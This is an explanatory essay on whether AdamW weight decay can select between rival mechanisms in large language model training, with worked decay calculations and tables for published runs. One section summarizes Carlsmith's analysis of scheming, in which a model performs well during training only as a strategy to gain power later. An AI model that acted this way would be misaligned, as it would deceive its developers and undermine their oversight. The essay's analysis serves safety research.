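# Is weight decay strong enough to select among solutions in frontier language model training?

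## What is being asked, and what would count as strong enough?

Weight decay shrinks a neural network's weights slightly at each training step. Engineers long valued it for discouraging networks from memorizing their training examples. In some arguments about the safety of advanced AI, it is also a weak, constant pressure that could determine which internal mechanism a network ends up with when several would do equally well on the training data. The question is whether that pressure is strong enough to do this in the training of the largest language models.

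### Weights, loss and the AdamW update

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic, and its weights are the adjustable numbers in it. A language model uses its weights to assign a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next in a text. The training loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed, averaged over many tokens. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0.

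Training lowers the loss in small steps. At each step, the training program takes a batch of text and computes the gradient, which lists, for each weight, how fast the loss on that batch would rise if that weight increased slightly. The optimizer is the rule that uses gradients to move each weight a short distance in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate, η, scales that distance, and engineers usually lower it over the course of a run. The weight norm is the square root of the sum of all the squared weights, and it measures how large the weights are overall.

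For most language model training the reference optimizer is still AdamW, according to Ranganath (2026), in *Navigating LLM Valley*, a survey that also covers newer alternatives such as Muon. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, introduced it. For a single weight w, one step of AdamW in its now usual form is

w ← w − η·u − η·λ·w, with u = m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)

Here m̂ is a running average of the weight's recent gradients, v̂ is a running average of their squares, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The normalized update u is therefore the average gradient divided by the gradient's typical size. It is near 1 or −1 when the weight's gradients keep pointing the same way, and near 0 when they mostly cancel. The last term is the weight decay, with coefficient λ. It pulls w towards zero in proportion to w and does not depend on the gradient. With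 η = 0.0006 and λ = 0.1, the decay term alone multiplies a weight by 0.99994 at each step.

*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) describes λ = 0.1 as a kind of default in pretraining runs with known settings. How much decay this value produces depends on the update formula. PyTorch's AdamW implementation (*Source code for torch.optim.adamw*) multiplies λ by the learning rate, as above, and sets λ to 0.01 by default. Loshchilov and Hutter's original algorithm leaves the base learning rate out of the decay term, so a λ of 0.1 there would remove up to a tenth of every weight at every step.

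In plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), where each update is the gradient times η, weight decay is equivalent to adding a penalty to the loss proportional to the squared weight norm. Training then trades off small norm against the loss. Loshchilov and Hutter proved that this equivalence fails for optimizers that rescale each weight's gradient. If Adam, AdamW's predecessor, minimizes a loss with the penalty added, it divides the penalty's gradient by √v̂ along with everything else, so weights with large gradients hardly shrink. AdamW applies decay as a separate step, which shrinks all weights at the same relative rate, but the quantity this step keeps small is not quite the plain norm.

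### One-pass training and the old reason for decay

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict a very large body of general text. Most pretraining is one-pass, meaning the model is trained on nearly every token once. Image classifiers are usually trained for many epochs, or complete passes through a fixed dataset. This repetition allows overfitting, in which a network lowers its loss on examples it has already trained on without getting better on new ones.

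In one-pass training every batch is new text, so the loss on each batch also measures performance on unseen data, and a network gains nothing from memorizing an example it will not see again. In *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?* (2023), D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues trained an image classifier for 5 million iterations on datasets of 10,000 to 5 million images, or 500 passes down to one. With many passes the network reached zero training error despite weight decay, though decay still improved its results on new images. With a single pass the gap between training and test performance vanished. They also trained a language model of 124 million weights and found almost no gap even without decay. Brown and colleagues, who trained OpenAI's GPT-3, said they used weight decay for "a small amount of regularization", meaning protection against overfitting, but D'Angelo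 and colleagues doubt that this was the main benefit. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that when ordinary models with a billion weights were trained for one pass over 96 billion tokens, weight decay brought no benefit and the models without it converged faster.

The one-pass picture needs two qualifications. First, Han and colleagues measured a gap between validation loss and training loss in their billion-weight models, and it shrank steadily as they raised λ, so some memorization survives and decay reduces it. Second, developers are starting to run out of fresh text. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) describes a shift towards many epochs over a fixed corpus, where overfitting returns. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) estimate that a token in a second epoch is still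 worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a fresh one, but that repeated tokens fall to half the value of fresh ones after about four to five epochs at ordinary training budgets. Their models were far smaller than frontier systems and used no weight decay, so the figures could differ in a frontier run that uses it.

Post-training is the other exception to one-pass training. After pretraining, developers fine-tune a model on smaller sets of example answers, and *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes that many pipelines, including Llama 3's, run this phase for several epochs. "One-pass" therefore describes pretraining, which supplies most of the steps and most of the decay, but it may not describe all of a model's training.

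### Two mechanisms, one loss

One-pass training works against a mechanism that merely memorizes examples, because memorizing them doesn't lower the loss on fresh batches. But it doesn't favor either of two mechanisms that make the same predictions on every document of the kind the training data contain.

Rival solutions are mechanisms that give the same training loss, or nearly the same. For example, suppose a network must give a score of 1 to French documents and 0 to all others, and every French document in the training data has a language tag at the top. One mechanism reads the tag, and another recognizes French words. Their outputs are identical on the training data, and more data from the same source won't distinguish them, because every new French document will also have the tag. Their outputs differ only on French documents without the tag.

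Suppose the tag enters the network as the number 2 and the French words as the number 1, and the score is 2a + b, where a and b are the two weights. The setting a = 0.5, b = 0 is the tag reader, and a = 0, b = 1 is the word reader. Every other setting with 2a + b = 1 fits the training data just as well. Raising a by 0.1 while lowering b by 0.2 is a loss-neutral direction, meaning that the loss does not change. The loss has zero gradient along it, so even a tiny extra pull, such as weight decay, could determine where the weights end up.

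### Why the choice might matter: scheming

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) examines whether training might produce models that perform well in training as a strategy for gaining power later, for themselves or for other AIs. Carlsmith calls this scheming, and others call it deceptive alignment. He estimated a probability of about 25% that today's basic methods would produce a schemer if used to train a goal-directed model somewhat above human level that understands how it is being trained. A schemer and a model that pursues the goal its developers intended could behave alike throughout training. They would then be rival solutions, and something other than training performance would have to select between them.

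One argument is that simplicity favours schemers. Many goals would give a model a reason to scheme, while a model that performs well without scheming needs a goal closely tied to what training rewards. So some schemer goals are probably simpler than any goal that would make a model perform well without scheming. Whether this makes a schemer more likely depends on what "simple" means and on whether training favours simplicity.

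Carlsmith separates two meanings of simplicity. Re-writing simplicity measures the length of the program that would result from rewriting the network's algorithm in a language such as Python. The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger uses this notion, but one difficulty is that the length depends on the programming language. Parameter simplicity measures the number of weights (parameters) the network uses to carry out the algorithm. Carlsmith mostly works with parameter simplicity, because weights are demonstrably a scarce resource in training. Weight norm is a third measure, and it can differ from both. One weight of size 1 and a hundred weights of size 0.1 have the same norm, though the second arrangement uses a hundred times as many parameters.

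Carlsmith also distinguishes two ways in which training could favour simplicity. A simpler algorithm might increase reward, because it leaves more weights free for other work and so the model performs better. ("Reward" here covers any training signal, including the loss.) He finds this explanation most compelling. Alternatively, simplicity might be an extra criterion that operates even between models that perform equally well, which machine learning researchers call an inductive bias. As possible evidence for this, Carlsmith cites work by Mingard and colleagues suggesting that randomly chosen weights implement simple functions more often than complicated ones.

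Weight decay is another obvious candidate for the extra criterion. It acts at every step regardless of what the batch contains, and it would keep acting even if the loss were flat. Carlsmith compares an extra criterion to the unknown tastes of a house buyer who mainly wants the lowest price. Anyone predicting the purchase should look at prices first, and the tastes may only break ties.

Carlsmith begins with a generous upper bound on how much simpler a schemer's goal could be. If at most 1% of a trillion-parameter model stores concepts as complex as honesty, and the model has at least 10,000 of them, then each takes at most a million parameters on average. A schemer that did without the concept of honesty would therefore save about a millionth of the model. But a schemer has to understand concepts like honesty and reward to perform well, so it has to store them just as a non-schemer does.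 Any difference would then be in the parameters needed to turn an existing concept into a goal, which Carlsmith pictures as a pointer into a database of concepts.

If the database holds 2^50 concepts (about 10^15), 50 binary digits are enough to give each one its own address. If each digit takes one parameter, then pointing at the simplest suitable non-scheming goal takes at most about 50 more parameters than pointing at the simplest schemer goal, which is one twenty-billionth of the parameters in a trillion-parameter model.

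The estimate assumes that the goal is a separable part of the network, with everything else the same in both models; that the network's addresses are reasonably efficient; and that the non-scheming goal has an address of roughly average length. Carlsmith offers it as an intuition pump and expects the details to be tricky. He also notes that a schemer has to reason about when to play along and when to defect, and that this reasoning may take up parameters, which could reverse the comparison. He concludes that schemers probably can have simpler goals, other things equal, but that the differences may be quite small.

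Weight decay acts on each weight separately, so a weight that serves no purpose shrinks at the same relative rate whether it is one of 50 or one of a billion. Even if only 50 parameters in a trillion are surplus, the small number does not limit how fast decay removes them. It does limit how much there is to gain from removing them. If simplicity matters only because it frees weights for other uses, 50 weights can make almost no difference to the loss.

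### Three tests

Weight decay is strong enough if it determines which of two competing solutions a model learns. A large λ or a visible effect on the model's loss doesn't show this, because decay might stabilize a run or improve its final loss without affecting which solution the model learns. To determine that, decay must meet three conditions, all for the same pair of solutions.

Weight decay needs enough time to act. The total decay of a run is the sum of η·λ (the learning rate times the decay coefficient) over all its steps, and a weight that gets no support from the gradients shrinks to about e^(−total decay) of its original size. A total decay of 0.1 leaves 90% of the weight, 1 leaves 37%, and 5 leaves less than 1%. The small language model runs of D'Angelo and colleagues lasted 50,000 steps, with a learning rate that peaked at 0.0006 and fell tenfold along a cosine curve. With λ =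 0.1, the total decay is about 1.65, so an unsupported weight from the start of the run would finish at about a fifth of its size. The unsupported weights of a mechanism that forms halfway through would keep about two thirds of their size, because the learning rate is already falling. Scheming requires abilities that a model is unlikely to have early in training, so the decay that remains after a mechanism appears matters more than the total for the run.

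Decay must also be strong enough to counter the gradients on the same weights. In AdamW, the two cancel when the average normalized update is as large as λ times the weight and points the other way. The learning rate multiplies both, so it doesn't affect this balance. In the French example, a few untagged French documents in the training data would be enough to create a gradient in favour of the word reader, which decay would then have to overcome. Even where the average gradient is zero, the normalized update varies from batch to batch, and this noise can move a weight further than a slow, steady pull does. Competing solutions in a real network may also not lie along a line of constant loss, in which case decay would have to raise the loss to move the weights from one to the other.

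The remaining test is whether decay favours the right kind of solution. Decay favours small weights, and the mechanism with the smallest weights need not be one that anyone would call simple or safe. In the French example, the tag reader has a squared norm of 0.25 and the word reader a squared norm of 1, only because the tag enters the network as a larger number. The solution with the lowest norm is a mixture, a = 0.4 and b = 0.2, which takes four fifths of its score from the tag and would give an untagged French document a score of 0.2. A schemer's goal could likewise use fewer parameters and still have the larger norm, if those parameters have to be large.

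## How long do training updates survive weight decay in large runs?

Whether weight decay has enough time to act on a mechanism depends on λ, the learning rate and the number of steps. Several developers publish these settings, so one can calculate how much of an update from any point in a run remains in the weights at the end.

### A weight as a sum of fading updates

Consider a single weight that starts at w₀, and let the learning rate stay constant for now. Each step multiplies the weight by 1 − ηλ and then subtracts the update η·u. After one step the weight is

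w₁ = (1 − ηλ)·w₀ − η·u₁

and after two steps it is

w₂ = (1 − ηλ)²·w₀ − (1 − ηλ)·η·u₁ − η·u₂

By then the starting value has shrunk twice and the update from step 1 has shrunk once, while the update from step 2 is still intact. Every further step shrinks everything already in the weight and adds one new update at full size. If the learning rate varies, so that step t uses η_t, the weight after T steps is

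w_T = S(0)·w₀ − [S(1)·η₁·u₁ + S(2)·η₂·u₂ + … + S(T)·η_T·u_T]

where S(t) is the product of the factors (1 − ηλ) for all the steps after step t. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, call this product the cumulative weight decay. It is the fraction of update t that survives to the end of the run. Because ηλ is tiny, S(t) is almost exactly e^(−D), where D is the sum of ηλ over the steps that remain. For the starting value, D is the total decay of the run.

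With a constant learning rate η and weight decay λ, an update shrinks to 37% of its original size after 1/(ηλ) steps, the decay time. If η = 0.0001 and λ = 0.1, each step removes one part in 100,000, so the decay time is 100,000 steps. The half-life is ln 2 times that, or about 69,000 steps, and after about 460,000 steps 1% of the update is left. Doubling either η or λ halves all of these times.

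Batch size isn't in the formula, but it determines how many steps a given amount of text supplies. Doubling the batch while leaving η and λ alone halves the total decay over the same text, so training on more tokens doesn't always mean more time for decay. OLMo 2 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, had trained on about 3.9 trillion tokens by step 925,000, where an experiment in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) resumed its training. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a run that covered 45 trillion tokens in only about 447,000 steps, because each batch held 100.6 million tokens.

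Wang and Aitchison (2024), in *How to set AdamW's weight decay*, pointed out that the sum above is an exponential moving average, meaning a running average that replaces a small fraction of itself with the newest value at each step. The AdamW step can be rewritten as

w_t = (1 − ηλ)·w_{t−1} + ηλ·(−u_t/λ)

so the fraction replaced at each step is ηλ, and the values that enter the average are the normalized updates with their sign reversed, divided by λ. The decay time is roughly how many steps back the average reaches. Suppose a weight's normalized update averages −0.002 for several decay times. With λ = 0.1 the weight settles near 0.02, wherever it started.

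Some developers now choose λ to give a desired averaging timescale. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports using this method for its open models, the largest of which has 375 billion weights.

The moving-average view treats the updates as a fixed list of numbers, but each update depends on the weights at the time, a limitation that Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Straight to Zero*. Without a particular early update, all the later ones would have been different. The formula therefore gives only an update's direct contribution to the final weights, which can be much smaller than its full influence on them.

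### What a falling learning rate changes

Decay acts in proportion to the learning rate, so it weakens as the learning rate falls. Bergsma and colleagues worked out that update t's share of the final average is η_t·λ·S(t), and that all the shares, including that of the starting weights, add up to 1. When the learning rate falls, late updates enter with smaller shares, so earlier ones make up more of the total. The average becomes flatter and reaches further back than the decay time at the peak learning rate would suggest.

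If the learning rate falls linearly from its peak to zero and the total decay over the run is D, the decay remaining after a fraction s of the steps is D·(1 − s)², so an update made at that point keeps exp(−D·(1 − s)²) of its size. With D = 8, the starting weights keep 0.03% of their size, an update from halfway through keeps 14%, and an update from the three-quarter mark keeps 61%. A constant learning rate with the same total decay would leave 2% of the halfway update and 14% of the three-quarter one. Under the linear schedule, updates from about three quarters of the way through contribute most to the final weights, because decay has erased most of the early updates and the last ones were small when they were made.

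According to Bergsma and colleagues, the predominant learning rate schedule for language models has been a short warm-up from near zero, followed by a cosine curve down to 10% of the peak. The learning rate averages 55% of its peak over such a curve. About 24% of the run's total decay remains at the halfway point, and about 7% at the three-quarter mark. A mechanism that a model first learns late in pretraining therefore undergoes much less decay than the run's total.

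### What developers disclose

OpenAI set the pattern for λ with GPT-3, training every version with λ = 0.1 and a learning rate that followed a cosine curve down to 10% of its peak over 260 billion tokens (*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, 2020). Microsoft and NVIDIA followed a similar recipe for Megatron-Turing NLG, a model with 530 billion weights. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) reports a peak learning rate of 0.00005 and a schedule of 340 billion tokens in batches of 3.9 million, which comes to about 86,000 steps, or slightly more because the run began with smaller batches. The total decay is about 0.24, too little to erase much, and 79% of each initial weight would have survived to the end.

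Later runs had more steps, higher learning rates or both. The table below gives the total decay for each of eight runs, calculated from its disclosed settings. The last two columns show what share of an update made at the start of the run, and of one made halfway through, survives to the end. The developers did not publish these figures.

| Run | Peak η | Schedule | λ | Steps | Total decay | Left of the earliest updates | Left of halfway updates |
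|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron-Turing NLG 530B (2022) | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | cosine to 10% | 0.1 | 86,000 | 0.24 | 79% | 94% |
| OLMo-1B (2024) | 4 × 10⁻⁴ | cosine to 10% | 0.1 | 477,000 | 10.5 | 0.003% | 8% |
| Llama 3 405B (2024) | 8 × 10⁻⁵ | cosine to 1% | 0.1 (assumed) | 1,200,000 | 4.8 | 0.8% | 40% |
| GLM-4.5 (2025) | 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ | cosine to 10% | 0.1 | over 234,000 | over 3.2 | under 4% | under 46% |
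| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (2026) | 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ | constant, then cosine to 10% | 0.1 | at least 424,000 | about 9–11 | under 0.02% | 0.3–4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | constant, then cosine to 10% | 0.1 | at least 350,000 | about 5–7 | 0.1–0.4% | 3–15% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (2026) | 2.6 × 10⁻⁴ | constant to 28T tokens, cosine to 10% at 40T, constant to 45T | 0.1 | 447,000 | 9.0 | 0.01% | 4% |
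| Beam (2026) | 7.6 × 10⁻⁴ | cosine to 0.1% | 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ per step at the peak | 473,000 | 32 | none | 9% |

Some rows rest on assumptions. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports the learning rate and number of steps for Llama 3 405B, but λ is assumed to be 0.1, the value Bordt and colleagues used. The OLMo-1B settings come from *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026), whose experiments copied the model's public configuration where possible.

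The figures for GLM-4.5, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, are lower bounds because the table counts only the first 15 trillion tokens, at the full batch size of 64 million. The run was longer, since *GLM-4.5* (2025) describes settings that changed after that point.

The two DeepSeek-V4 runs have ranges because *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) doesn't give the exact point where the learning rate starts to decline, only that it stays at its peak for "most of the training" and declines near the end. The ranges run from no decline to a decline over the whole second half of training. All the DeepSeek models and GLM-4.5 use Muon for most of their weights, an optimizer that makes a weight matrix's update the same size in all directions. The table assumes that these models' decay step multiplies λ by the learning rate, as PyTorch's AdamW does.

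Beam's weight decay instead follows the square of the learning rate schedule, a rule developed for networks with normalization layers (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). The report gives the shrinkage per step directly. The warm-up lasted 3,547 steps, or 0.75% of training, which implies about 473,000 steps in all.

The developers of all these models released technical details of their training runs. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish learning rates, decay coefficients or step counts for their current flagship models, so the table may not represent them. The open models still suggest a range of plausible values. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) lists peak learning rates including 8 × 10⁻⁵ for Llama 3 405B, 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ for Meta's OPT-175B and 3 × 10⁻⁴ for InternLM2 20B. If λ = 0.1, which Bergsma and colleagues call typical, the decay times at those peaks are about 125,000,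 83,000 and 33,000 steps.

Every run in the table except Megatron-Turing NLG had enough total decay to erase nearly all of the direct contribution of the earliest updates. This may not have been deliberate. Wang and Aitchison found in small models that the best λ falls as the dataset grows, and *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) reports that training with fewer passes over the data calls for less decay. Yet λ has mostly stayed at 0.1 while runs have grown from hundreds of billions of tokens to tens of trillions.

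Total decay also does not always increase with model size. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion weights, had less total decay than DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with 284 billion, because DeepSeek trained the larger model with a lower learning rate and larger batches.

The table's figures apply only to weights that decay acts on. Beam's developers exempted biases and the gains of normalization layers (learned multipliers that rescale a layer's signals). *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the Allen Institute's Olmo 3 models have no decay on their embeddings, which turn tokens into vectors. Decay would not shrink the part of a mechanism that is stored in exempt weights.

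### When a mechanism appears late

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has the most complete schedule, so it best shows how much decay remains for a mechanism learned partway through pretraining. At the peak learning rate, the decay time was about 38,500 steps, or 3.9 trillion tokens, which is 9% of the run. An update made at 28 trillion tokens, when the learning rate began to fall, keeps 16% of its size at the end of the run. At 34 trillion tokens, the developers extended the training sequences to a million tokens each. The total decay exponent from that point is about 0.54, so a weight that gets no further gradient support keeps 58% of its size. The learning rate was at its floor from 40 trillion tokens, and decay over the last five trillion removes only 12%.

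So if a mechanism first formed when training on million-token sequences began, weight decay could have removed at most 42% of it, even if no gradient supported it.

Beam shows the same pattern more strongly. Its total decay of 32 is by far the largest in the table, but most of it comes early in the run, leaving only about 2.4 after the halfway point and less than 0.1 after the three-quarter mark. About 91% of an update made at the three-quarter mark would survive to the end of the run, compared with about 87% for Llama 3 405B, whose total decay is only 4.8.

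In Llama 3 405B and Beam, a mechanism that appears in the last quarter of pretraining undergoes almost no decay, although their total decay differs by a factor of nearly seven. Late updates decay more when the learning rate stays high for longer, as in the DeepSeek schedules. An update made three quarters of the way through DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's pretraining keeps 56% of its size by the end.

### Do models forget what decay erases?

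The formula describes a model's weights. Bordt and colleagues tested whether the model's behaviour follows them by leaking benchmark questions into its training data. Benchmarks are fixed sets of questions that developers use to measure language models, and a model that has seen some of the questions in training may score well because it has seen the answers. The researchers controlled which questions they leaked and when, so they could measure how long the advantage lasted.

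They trained models of 124 million to 1.6 billion weights and inserted questions from seven benchmarks at random positions in the training text, repeating each question between 4 and 144 times. They measured how much each model remembered by the difference in its accuracy between these questions and 10,000 others kept out of training.

In the main experiment, a model with 124 million weights saw the leaked questions only during its second block of 2.5 billion tokens, then continued on clean text. Each block is 20 tokens per weight, which follows the Chinchilla rule of thumb for efficient training. After one block of clean text, the model still did better on the leaked questions, however often they had appeared. After five blocks, the advantage was gone, even for questions it had seen 144 times. When the model instead trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens after the leak, the forgetting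 stopped partway. New text was important to the forgetting, so the result applies to one-pass training and may not carry over to training with many epochs.

They took the model from just after the leak and continued training with four different values of λ, including 1 and the usual 0.1, keeping everything else the same. Larger values made the model forget faster. Forgetting took about 120 steps in the fastest case and tens of thousands with λ = 0.1. In all four cases, the model's advantage on leaked questions shrank faster than weight decay alone would shrink the updates from the leak. The researchers therefore adopted the working rule that a model forgets training examples at least as fast as decay erases the updates from those examples.

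They then applied the rule to larger runs. For OLMo-7B, updates from the first 40% of training decay to nearly zero by the end, and for Llama 3 405B, updates from the first 10% do. "Nearly zero" is used loosely here, since with the settings in the table, about 2% of an update made at the 10% mark of the Llama run survives. In the 124-million-weight model, even the random starting weights had not completely faded by the end.

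Bordt and colleagues call the extension to large runs a heuristic, since they lacked the resources to test it, and they assumed the value of λ for Llama 3 405B. They tested only benchmark questions, and note that a model might take longer to forget random strings or other unique text. They also note that early training data still affects the final weights by shaping the path of training, even after its direct contribution has gone. *Delayed Effects of Temporary Weight Decay in Muon Pretraining* (2026) applied weight decay for only part of the run, in models of 162 million to 3.4 billion weights, and reports effects that appear later.

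The most important caveat for selection is that models also forget without weight decay, because new gradient updates overwrite old ones. When Bordt and colleagues repeated the main experiment with λ = 0, the model still forgot most of what it had gained from the leak, though somewhat more slowly. After five blocks of clean text, it kept a small advantage on the questions it had seen 144 times.

A second experiment suggests that this overwriting can cause most of the forgetting. The researchers resumed training OLMo-1B from step 369,000 and inserted each question from four benchmarks four times, which raised its accuracy on them by an average of 15 percentage points. After about 3,500 further steps on clean text, 96% of that gain had disappeared. At the highest learning rate in the model's schedule, with λ = 0.1, decay would have removed at most 13% of an update over that many steps, so almost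 all of the forgetting must have come from the new updates.

In OLMo-7B, a similar leak raised accuracy by 17 points, and 87% of the gain disappeared over the next 25,000 steps. This model has 5.9 times as many weights as the smaller one and took about 5.9 times as many tokens to forget. If forgetting time kept growing in proportion to model size, a frontier model would forget a single example much more slowly than these two did, but the researchers tested no model with more than 7 billion weights.

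### Decay after pretraining

Developers usually follow supervised fine-tuning on example answers with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and a scoring system rewards the better ones. Both stages use far lower learning rates and far fewer steps than pretraining, so the same sum gives a very different result.

With a learning rate of η = 10⁻⁶ and a coefficient of λ = 0.1, weight decay shrinks weights by 0.1% over 10,000 steps. The decay time at these settings, 1/(ηλ), is 10 million steps.

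Published settings produce decay about this weak or weaker. *OLMo* (2024) reports fine-tuning at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶, then direct preference optimization (training on pairs of better and worse answers) at 5 × 10⁻⁷, both with weight decay set to 0. For OLMo 2, the developers tried fine-tuning rates from 10⁻⁶ to 5 × 10⁻⁶ and found 4 × 10⁻⁶ best. They ran reinforcement learning at 3 × 10⁻⁷ for the model with 13 billion weights and 4 × 10⁻⁷ for the one with 7 billion (*2 OLMo 2 Furious*, 2025). If λ had been 0.1, the decay time would have been 2.5 million steps for the fine-tuning and at least 25 million for the reinforcement learning.

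Experiments outside the large labs span a wider range. The fine-tuning runs in *The Finetuner's Fallacy* used λ = 10⁻⁷, which gives a decay time of at least 100 billion steps. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* used λ = 0.1 with a peak learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁵. Even with those settings, 1,000 steps would shrink a weight by only about 0.2%. A total decay of 1 would take around 460,000 steps, or up to 480 billion tokens at that study's batch size, which is far more than an ordinary fine-tuning set contains.

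Mid-training is a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning in which developers train on selected data. The amount that weight decay removes in this stage also falls between the two. For the Olmo 3 model with 32 billion weights, the mid-training learning rate started at 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ and decreased linearly. Assuming λ is 0.1, weight decay would remove about 10% of an unsupported weight every 10,000 steps, roughly a hundred times as much as in the fine-tuning example above.

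At these settings, weight decay barely changes a new mechanism produced by fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, or any of its rivals. It also has too little time to remove mechanisms left over from pretraining that the model no longer needs. This matters for scheming because a model might learn to pursue goals over long tasks mainly through reinforcement learning. Any competition between a schemer's goal and an honest one would then take place after most of the decay was over.

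Closed labs may run reinforcement learning for much longer than these open projects do, but they would need vastly more steps to change the conclusion. Even at λ = 0.1 and η = 10⁻⁵, which is 25 times the learning rate that OLMo 2 7B used for reinforcement learning, a total decay of 1 takes a million steps. A higher λ would reduce that number, but nothing in the open reports suggests that any developer uses one.

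### Why erasing an update does not remove a mechanism

In the DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash run, less than 0.1% of any update from the first tenth of training remains in the final weights. The model can still keep abilities it gained then. For example, a language model learns basic grammar early, and grammar helps it predict almost every later document. When decay weakens the weights behind grammar, predictions get slightly worse, and the next gradients push those weights back up.

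A small average update is enough to maintain the weight of 0.02 from the moving-average example. With η = 0.0001 and λ = 0.1, decay removes 0.0000002 from the weight at each step, and an average normalized update of −0.002 puts the same amount back. A normalized update can be close to 1 in size when a weight's gradients all agree. After 500,000 steps, or five decay times, less than 1% of the contribution from the updates that originally built the weight remains. Later updates have replaced the rest, so the weight is still 0.02 and the mechanism has not changed.

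Even a rarely used mechanism can be reinforced often in a large run. If documents average 1,000 tokens, a batch of 100.6 million tokens holds about 100,000 documents, so a type of document that occurs once in a million would appear about every ten steps. At the peak learning rate of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, decay removes only 0.026% of a weight in ten steps. Rarity alone therefore doesn't mean that decay will remove a mechanism, but the decay time can't establish whether the gradient from one document in a million is strong enough to replace that loss.

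Given enough time, decay can erase whatever the gradients do not replace. For two rival solutions, this is the difference between them, because the loss depends only on their combined output. In the language-tag example, the score for a French document is 2a + b, where a is the weight on the tag and b the weight on French words. Suppose training has reached the solution that uses only the tag, a = 0.5 and b = 0. Decay shrinks a, the score drops below 1, and the gradient raises both a and b to restore it. Because some of the increase goes to b, a does not fully recover.

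Under plain SGD with weight decay, the weights move along the line 2a + b = 1 towards the solution with the smallest norm, a = 0.4 and b = 0.2. Their distance from that solution is multiplied by e^(−D), where D is the total decay since the start. (AdamW would move towards a different mixture in this example, at the same rate.) With D = 9, the total for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the weights would reach a = 0.4 and b = 0.2 to three decimal places. If the network had become a tag reader only when that run moved to million-token sequences, D would be 0.54 and the weights would end at about a = 0.46 and b = 0.08, a little more than 40% of the way there. After the fine-tuning example above, with D = 0.001, they would be at a = 0.4999 and b = 0.0002.

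## What happens to weight norms in networks with normalization layers?

In the French example, doubling both a and b doubles the score, so the training data determine how large the weights have to be. But large language models contain normalization layers, which rescale a list of signals to a standard size before the next layer uses it. If a weight matrix's output goes straight into such a layer, doubling every weight in the matrix doesn't change the layer's output. Weight decay can then shrink the matrix without raising the loss, so it is unclear what a pull towards small weights could select.

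### Why updates lengthen a weight matrix

A weight matrix W is scale-invariant if L(cW) = L(W) for every positive number c, where L is the loss. The loss then depends on the direction of W, meaning the proportions among its weights, but not on its norm.

Since the loss stays the same along the line from zero through W, the gradient is perpendicular to W. By Pythagoras' theorem, a step perpendicular to W always makes W longer. If W has norm 10 and the step has length 0.1, the new norm is √(100 + 0.01), or about 10.0005. Without decay, the norm would keep growing this way for the whole run.

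AdamW divides each gradient by its typical size, so its steps are about the same size whatever the norm of a weight matrix W. Each step turns W through an angle of about η‖u‖/‖W‖, where η is the learning rate and ‖u‖ is the norm of the normalized update for the whole matrix. This ratio is the effective learning rate. If the norm of W doubles, the same η changes the network half as fast. Weight decay counteracts growth in the norm, so it keeps W turning even though shrinking W does not directly reduce the loss.

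### Which weights are scale-invariant

Nearly all current large language models are transformers, in which attention layers let each token draw information from earlier tokens. A query matrix and a key matrix turn each token's vector into a query and a key, and the dot product of one token's query with another's key gives an attention score. A value matrix determines what information passes between tokens. The other large matrices are in feed-forward layers, which process each token separately.

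| Weights | Does their overall size affect the loss? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Query and key matrices, with QK normalization | No | The layer divides each query and key by its own size before computing scores |
| Query and key matrices, without QK normalization | Yes | Larger queries and keys give larger scores, which concentrate attention on fewer tokens |
| Value, attention-output and feed-forward matrices | Partly | Their outputs join a running sum, and later layers normalize the whole sum |
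| Embeddings and the gains of normalization layers | Yes | Their size carries information that later layers use |

The invariance isn't perfect even in the first row, because implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to prevent division by zero. In the third row, doubling one matrix increases its contribution to the sum relative to the others, which can change the output.

The network can often compensate for this. Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* that if a normalization layer with a learned gain comes just before a matrix, halving the matrix and doubling the gain leaves the network's function unchanged. Many developers, including Beam's, exempt the gains from decay, so a gain can grow to offset the shrinkage of a matrix without being decayed itself. Wen and colleagues treat exact scale invariance as a useful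 approximation for most of a transformer's weight matrices.

### The equilibrium norm

Growth from updates and shrinkage from decay eventually balance. To find where, suppose that the gradients are pure noise and leave out momentum, the averaging of gradients over recent steps. Each weight's normalized update then has a typical size of 1 and a random sign. Let r be the root-mean-square size of the weights. Decay multiplies r² by about 1 − 2ηλ at each step, and the update adds η², so

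r² ← (1 − 2ηλ)·r² + η²

The two effects cancel when 2ηλr² = η², which gives

r = √(η/(2λ))

With η = 0.0001 and λ = 0.1, the typical weight settles at a magnitude of r ≈ 0.022. Each step then rotates the matrix by η/r = √(2ηλ) ≈ 0.0045 radians, or about a quarter of a degree. Neither value depends on the data or the starting weights.

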